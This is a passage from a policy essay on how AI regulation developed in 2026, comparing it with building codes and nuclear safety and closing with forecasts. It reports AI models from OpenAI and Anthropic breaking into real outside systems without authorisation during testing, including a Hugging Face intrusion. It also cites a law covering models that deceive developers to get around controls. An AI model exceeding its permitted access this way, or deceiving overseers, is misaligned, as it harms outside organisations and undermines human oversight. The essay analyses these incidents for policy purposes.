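Federal policymakers had started to act before July. On 7 April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). In early June, Trump signed an order on oversight of the most powerful models. The draft of the Great American AI Act came out the same week, shortly after the Illinois legislature had passed a frontier bill that required independent audits.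 *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that this timing was probably not a coincidence, since the federal draft adopted and expanded the audit idea.

Growing capability could account for both the incidents and the stricter bills. A model that can break into a well-defended company alarms legislators more, and it is also more likely to break into one by accident during a test. Congress might have toughened its bills in 2026 even if every test environment had contained its model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites both the incident and, separately, the abilities of the forthcoming Astra model as reasons for the company's new safeguards.

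The developers' calls to slow down are a less convincing rival explanation. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators access from inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. These calls came after the intrusions and may have been partly a response to them. If so, the incidents were still a cause, even if it was the executives who changed the senators' minds.

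Public opinion was also shifting before the summer. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a critical commentary, argues that Trump had begun to accept some AI regulation by March 2026 because voters were unhappy with technology companies and the midterm elections were coming. That is one writer's reading of his motives, but the intrusions came after March, so they cannot have started the change.

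The elections may explain some of the difference between the July and December bills. Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first FRONTIER Act with Trahan and four other members from both parties. The sponsors of the revised bill and the MONITOR Act are both Democrats. With their party about to take control of Congress, they had less reason to write bills that Republicans would accept. The SAFE AI Act is harder to explain this way because it has a Republican sponsor.

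The order of events is also weak evidence that the intrusions prompted the bills. Companies disclosed new intrusions so often after July that almost any bill introduced in the autumn would have followed one within weeks. Swiss flood reforms raise the same problem. And no similar legislature missed the news, so there is no comparison to show what Congress would have done without it.

The sequence does show that rules for frontier AI can come without an accident, at least when they mainly require companies to publish and follow their own plans. It cannot show that the intrusions caused the stricter bills, though they probably sped up and hardened proposals that people were already writing. The best evidence for this is what people said at the time. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts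 as their reasons for demanding binding standards. Some of the signatories, such as the Future of Life Institute, had wanted strict rules for years, and the incidents gave them a new argument. OpenAI, whose models had caused the most serious intrusion, backed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### The evidence dilemma

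AI policy researchers use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between locking in a bad rule and waiting while serious harm happens. A rule written in 2023 about how chatbots answer questions would barely have applied to agents that break into other companies' computers. But legislators who wait for certainty about the risk of biological weapons could end up getting it from an attack.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a safety rule would cost developers $200 million a year. There is an even chance that it works, in which case it prevents $500 million of harm a year on average, and an even chance that it does nothing. After one year the evidence will show which. The expected results over two years, in millions of dollars, are:

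Act now, repeal the rule if it is useless: 50 + 150 = 200

Wait for the evidence, then decide: 0 + 150 = 150

Act now, never revise the rule: 50 + 50 = 100

The expected first-year gain from acting is $50 million, which is half of the $500 million benefit, less the full $200 million cost. By the second year the government has learned whether the rule works, and it has an even chance of keeping a rule worth $300 million a year. Acting early does best if the government can revise the rule and worst if it cannot. The British Class 0 rating is an example of the worst case, because officials kept it long after a test had shown its flaws.

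The example makes waiting look better than it is in two ways. It treats the harm as an average, but no later rule can undo a catastrophe in the first year. It also assumes that a government will get the evidence without seeking it. The best evidence about AI models is in the developers' own records, so a government that waits without asking to see them may know little more a year later.

### What incident reports add

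SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all include disclosure and incident-reporting duties. These duties are an attempt to avoid the dilemma by gathering evidence while placing a fairly light burden on developers.

In the summer of 2026, one AI company's disclosure led another to find incidents it had missed. Anthropic's models had been entering real systems since April without the company's knowledge. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything. The weakness in the Citicorp tower, by contrast, stayed secret for 17 years.

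Reports inside a company can also fail, much as the warning from the British cladding test did. An OpenAI team noticed some of the models' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days.

A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many chances there were. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both numbers. Its three incidents involved six runs:

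6 / 141,006 = about 1 in 23,500

At that rate, about 43 in a million such tests would end in an intrusion. But the rate that matters for safety is how often a model with a working connection breaks into a real system. Many of the 141,006 runs may not have had a working connection, so that rate could be much higher.

The legal duties would probably have missed much of this. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, the summer's intrusions injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report them to California. A reporting duty that applies only after an injury gives little early warning. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system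 would have covered every intrusion described here, though officials would also receive many trivial reports.

For now, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The coalition complains in its letter that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Laws like SB 53 may also have made companies more willing to disclose incidents. If so, the rules helped bring the incidents to light, as well as being partly prompted by them.

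### Whether to rely on a crisis

Some people in the industry seem to expect no serious regulation until something terrible happens. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of one AI company told him governments will not step in until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster." By Russell's account, the executive regards that as the best case, because the alternative is that governments never step in. The remark is second-hand, and Russell does not name the executive. The belief is also convenient for someone running an AI company, since it makes restraint by a single firm look pointless. The state laws are already evidence against this belief, though they are not strong enough to stop a dangerous model.

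In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case for planning around a crisis. They think international rules are nearly impossible at present because the United States and China each want to win. They argue that a crisis could change that by shortening the time for decisions and weakening those who would normally block them, and they point to the nuclear safety norms that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crash.

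A list of these famous successes has the same flaw as a list of famous building reforms. But Wilkinson and colleagues also include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and do not claim that crises reliably lead to good rules. Their main finding is that crises lead to the best results where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on red lines, and give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to emergencies under conditions set beforehand.

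The summer of 2026 fits that finding quite well. Organisations able to investigate already existed. The British institute reported the incident from its own testing, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on OpenAI's models within about five weeks of the disclosure. The United States had no regulator with a clear legal power to order changes across the industry, and the response was mostly reports, pauses OpenAI imposed on itself and a voluntary accord.

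*Against Wake-Up Calls*, by Leicht, argues that counting on a shock to deliver a preferred policy is a large risk, since the shock may not come. Good safeguards could prevent the small harms that would have served as warnings, so that the first visible harm is very large and caused by a determined group. Near misses, Leicht says, rarely make national headlines and so change little. A shock may also go unrecognised, because an attack that used AI can look like any other cyberattack until investigators finish their work, and by then politicians have moved on.

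Even a shock that everyone notices can lead to the wrong response. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. If the first big scandal is about faked videos, legislators may write laws about faked videos, and they will already have taken their positions by the time a worse danger appears. Leicht recommends investing in ways to trace harm back to AI and building alliances with groups, such as trade unions, that may suddenly become important.

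Leicht seems to have been too pessimistic about near misses. The Hugging Face intrusion did limited damage, but the international press covered it within a day (for example, Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and it was still shaping the debate in Congress two months later. It helped that the story was easy to understand and that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot."

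The worry that rules will target past incidents and miss other risks looks more justified. The White House accord's controls against unexpected intrusions are sensible after the summer's events, but they do little about a person who asks a model for help with a virus.

Leicht is probably right about tracing, too. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent had attacked it, but only OpenAI's investigation established whose agent it was. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not notice. Those incidents are known only because Anthropic kept its test records and went back to read them.

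## What the building record predicts for AI, and where the comparison fails

If each stage takes as long as it has in recent cases, a finding about AI could become a binding rule in roughly two to four and a half years. The same kind of estimate for buildings was 21.5 years. But an AI test can go out of date within months, so even the shorter wait may be too long.

### The delay model applied to AI

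The building model added up the stages between a finding and a law. AI texts have no fixed editions, so the AI version leaves out the wait for a cycle to open. It also assumes that the research takes a year and that every proposal passes its first vote:

Code drafted by appointed experts: 12 months' research + 10 months' drafting = 22 months

New law: 12 months' research + 12 months in the legislature + 18 months before duties begin = 42 months

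Consensus standard: 12 months' research + 41 months from request to legal effect = 53 months

The ten months come from the EU's Code of Practice, the 41 months from the quality standard EN 18286, and the 18 months from the SAFE AI Act draft. The year of research and the year in the legislature are guesses. An expert code or a standard can skip the legislature only where a law already gives such documents some legal effect, as the AI Act does.

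Each of the three real figures comes from a single case, and neither of the finished EU texts sets a pass mark for frontier models. One that did would probably take longer to finish, because companies would have more reason to oppose it.

### How quickly a test goes stale

For the research group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued:

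18 months / 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32

36 months / 3.6 = 10 doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Suppose a regulator adopts a software test whose hardest task takes a skilled person eight hours, and the best models can do that task half the time. After 18 months, the best models would manage 256-hour tasks, about a month and a half of full-time work. After a three-year code cycle, they would manage 8,192-hour tasks, about four years of work. Every leading model would have passed the test long before then, so it would no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

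METR's own tests have already become outdated in this way. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the new set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In mid-January, Cotra had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March this already looked much too low.

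The 3.6-month doubling time may not last. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, which would mean about a 7-fold increase over 18 months and a 46-fold increase over three years. Progress could also speed up further. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The trend seems robust. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the figure for any one model could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

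### Why the doubling time does not measure danger

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks are mostly about software and AI research. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how likely an AI takeover is or how many jobs AI could replace.

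Equal multiples of an AI model's time horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a horizon 1,000 times longer does not make a model 1,000 times more capable, let alone 1,000 times more dangerous.

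How dangerous a model is depends on what information it can provide, who can use it and how well its safeguards work. A small improvement could give an attacker the one step they lack. Programming ability could improve enormously and might still add nothing to the risk from biological viruses.

Test scores may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts derived from METR's trend with the companies' own data on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google did. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert between different measures. But a test stops being useful once models pass it, whether or not they do as well at work. The doubling time is therefore a reasonable guide to how often a regulator must replace a software test,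 but a poor guide to the risk.

### Differences that should make AI rules faster

Few companies would have to comply with AI standards. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. American building rules reach builders through thousands of separate governments, whereas one large market can bind every major AI developer that wants to sell there, so refusals by individual states and towns matter less for AI. Industry control over committees is a greater danger than it is in building, because a handful of rich companies can agree on a position and send experts to every meeting. A hidden flaw would also affect most users at once.

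Most customers also use a model through the developer's servers, so a developer can add a new filter for all of them on the same day. Buildings have to be retrofitted one at a time, and some never are. AI therefore mostly avoids the decades-long delay between a new building rule and widespread protection. But an update can weaken a safeguard just as quickly. A certificate of occupancy is useful because a finished school changes little after inspection, whereas an AI rule would need to require a new check after every significant update.

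AI has little equivalent of the stock of old buildings, because developers usually retire a model within a few years. Models with released weights are the exception. The developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. This makes these models a worse problem than old buildings, which owners can pay to retrofit. Regulators cannot retrofit the downloaded copies, so rules for released weights have to take effect before the release.

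### Differences that should make them slower or weaker

Experts still disagree about what AI evaluations measure, which gives committees less to vote on. But AI regulators could set a provisional number by judgement, as earthquake committees did with the R factor, and publish a date for reviewing it.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could add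 to the risk, whereas publishing a plank test has no effect on tornadoes. But without the redacted evidence, outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions. As with the British cladding tests, an official with the power to act would need to see the full results and have a duty to respond.

The history of building codes offers little help with international competition, which has no close equivalent in building. A town that rejects a storm shelter rule mostly endangers its own residents, while a country that rejects AI rules may endanger everyone. Governments also fear that strict rules will let a rival get ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one analysis, because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Building history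 does show that governments will copy a cheap fix without a treaty, as Singapore did with scaffold netting.

An AI model can also get new tools, a bigger computing budget or a new version within months of its evaluation, whereas a steel door of a given design should stop the same plank every year. The lesson from the cladding tests, that a result covers only what the laboratory tested, applies to AI almost unchanged. An AI certificate should name the version, tools and safeguards tested, and should expire when any of them changes substantially.

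### Emergency and interim amendments

Building codes can change between editions. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) uses tentative interim amendments, which apply until the next edition. The technical committee votes separately on whether the change is right and whether it is an emergency, and three quarters of the voting members must say yes to both. The public can comment, and NFPA's Standards Council makes the final decision. One proposal was published in the May/June newsletter, with comments open until 12 July (NFPA, 2023). According to NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2024), a change to the fire door standard took effect only 20 days after the council issued it.

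The vote on whether an amendment is an emergency stops people from using the emergency route to avoid the normal process, but it can also block changes that most members support. A committee of the engineers' association IEEE voted on one emergency amendment to the National Electrical Code. Of 17 members who voted, 14 approved the content, but only ten agreed that it was an emergency, two short of the 12 required. One member thought the change could wait for the next edition. Another supported part of it because it eased the burden on manufacturers, so people can also use the emergency route to loosen a rule.

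An amendment can also go back and forth between committee and council. IFPA's *Emergency TIA attached* (2012) records a dispute over sprinkler antifreeze, which can ignite when it sprays onto a fire. One committee member complained that colleagues were ignoring larger fires, although the council had told them to consider items such as Christmas trees and upholstered furniture. The member expected the committee to pass the amendment and the council to reject it again.

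The closest AI proposal is the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. These orders could stop a dangerous model but would probably never fix an outdated test. The International Code Council's emergency procedure had a similar gap. It covers only an "immediate threat to health and safety," and ICC (2018) describes a task group's complaint that this left out mistakes and lesser hazards. A test that slowly stops working never looks like an immediate threat, so an AI law would need a routine way to replace tests every few months as well as an emergency power.

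### Approval of alternative methods

American codes also let builders depart from the text. Under the International Building Code, an official must approve a different material or design if the builder shows that it meets the code's intent and is at least as strong, fire-resistant and safe as what the code prescribes. The builder supplies the evidence, usually test reports. This lets a new product reach the market before a committee has written a rule for it.

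Letting applicants supply their own evidence of safety works badly when the official reviewing it knows less than they do. In England before the Grenfell fire, consultants could use tests on other walls to estimate how an untested cladding wall would burn, and inspectors had little basis for disagreeing. Requiring evidence that is too expensive causes the opposite problem by shutting out designs that may be safe, as the testing requirement for steel joints did after the Northridge earthquake.

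The closest AI parallel is the EU's option of showing compliance without signing the Code of Practice. Showing equivalence requires a baseline. An engineer can compare a new wall with an approved one of known fire resistance, but the Code of Practice does not set a level of safety for a developer to match. A developer could argue that its model is no more dangerous than a rival's that is already on sale. If regulators accepted that argument, the least careful company's model would become the baseline for everyone.

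### Performance requirements

A code can also require a result and leave the design to the builder, as the 10% limit on the chance of collapse does for new R factors. Such a rule suits a fast-changing technology because the limit can stay the same while designs and tests change.

England's requirement that walls "adequately" resist fire was also a performance requirement, but it set no numerical threshold. New Zealand adopted a performance-based code in the early 1990s, and builders then built thousands of houses whose walls let in water and rotted. In both countries, builders got more freedom before inspectors could reliably tell a good design from a bad one.

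Some AI researchers propose a version of this called "affirmative safety," which *The Nuclear Analogy* traces to nuclear regulation. The developer would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes a certificate that is a statistical form of this idea. A later test under the same conditions would either confirm or refute the certificate, and such a check would have helped England's inspectors.

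If no existing test can show that a risk is low, a regulator would have to either refuse every new model or accept the developer's reassurances. The law should therefore specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It could make stricter protections the default, as Anthropic chose to do for Claude Opus 4.

### Whether analogies prove anything

Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology say the two are too different, because AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, and companies lead AI development. *The Nuclear Analogy*, which reviews 43 works, argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

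Building codes are a good source of concepts and warnings for AI. The difference between having a standard and requiring someone to meet it matters for AI as much as for school shelters, and the British Class 0 rating shows the danger of trusting any test for more than it measures.

Building codes are less useful for thinking about the worst risks from AI, and could even mislead, because they make learning from accidents look normal. They deal mostly with failures that destroy one building or damage one city, after which engineers study the damage and improve the rules. If a single AI failure could kill millions of people, nuclear safety is a better guide, because nuclear engineers try to show in advance that the failure will not happen.

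The review's defence of analogies is also too generous. If both similarities and differences provide lessons, no fact could show that an analogy has failed. The problem is worse because the review included only works that drew insights for AI from nuclear history, so scholars who found nothing useful there would seldom appear.

The review acknowledges that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun. Building codes offer many more cases, since thousands of towns have made decisions about roofs, but having more cases doesn't make AI models any more similar to buildings. A fairer test is to state in advance what the comparison predicts, then check whether it happens.

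### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The percentages below are rough judgements. A "major AI incident" is one that meets California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| | Prediction | Deadline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least one of the European drafts on cybersecurity and logging, listed for publication in January and May 2027, will miss its date | 31 May 2027 | 75% |
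| Speed | No law or official standard in force in the US or EU will set a score or numerical risk limit that a frontier model must meet before release | 31 December 2027 | 85% |
| Spread | At least three more US states will require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, unless Congress blocks such laws first | 31 December 2028 | 70% |
| Spread | No more than one US state will require government approval before a frontier model's release | 31 December 2028 | 85% |
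| Trigger | Congress will not make licences compulsory for frontier models unless a major AI incident happens first | 31 December 2028 | 75% |
| Trigger | If a major AI incident happens in the US by the end of 2028, a binding federal rule aimed at that kind of harm will follow | 12 months after the incident | 65% |

The predictions about speed are based on the delays in European standards and the years engineers needed to agree on how to measure a building's safety. The predictions about spread depend on states copying cheap rules and resisting expensive ones, as they did with building codes. These predictions about spread could easily be wrong, because most states have no frontier developers and a strict rule would cost them little. White House opposition could also stop even cheap rules, as it seems to have done in Utah.

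The prediction about licences could come true for reasons unrelated to disasters. President Trump can veto a bill until January 2029, so two years without a licensing law would be weak evidence that strict rules need a catastrophe. A licensing law passed without a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against that claim. If that law also set a numerical limit before the end of 2027, the building record would have been a poor guide to both how quickly AI rules arrive and what triggers them.
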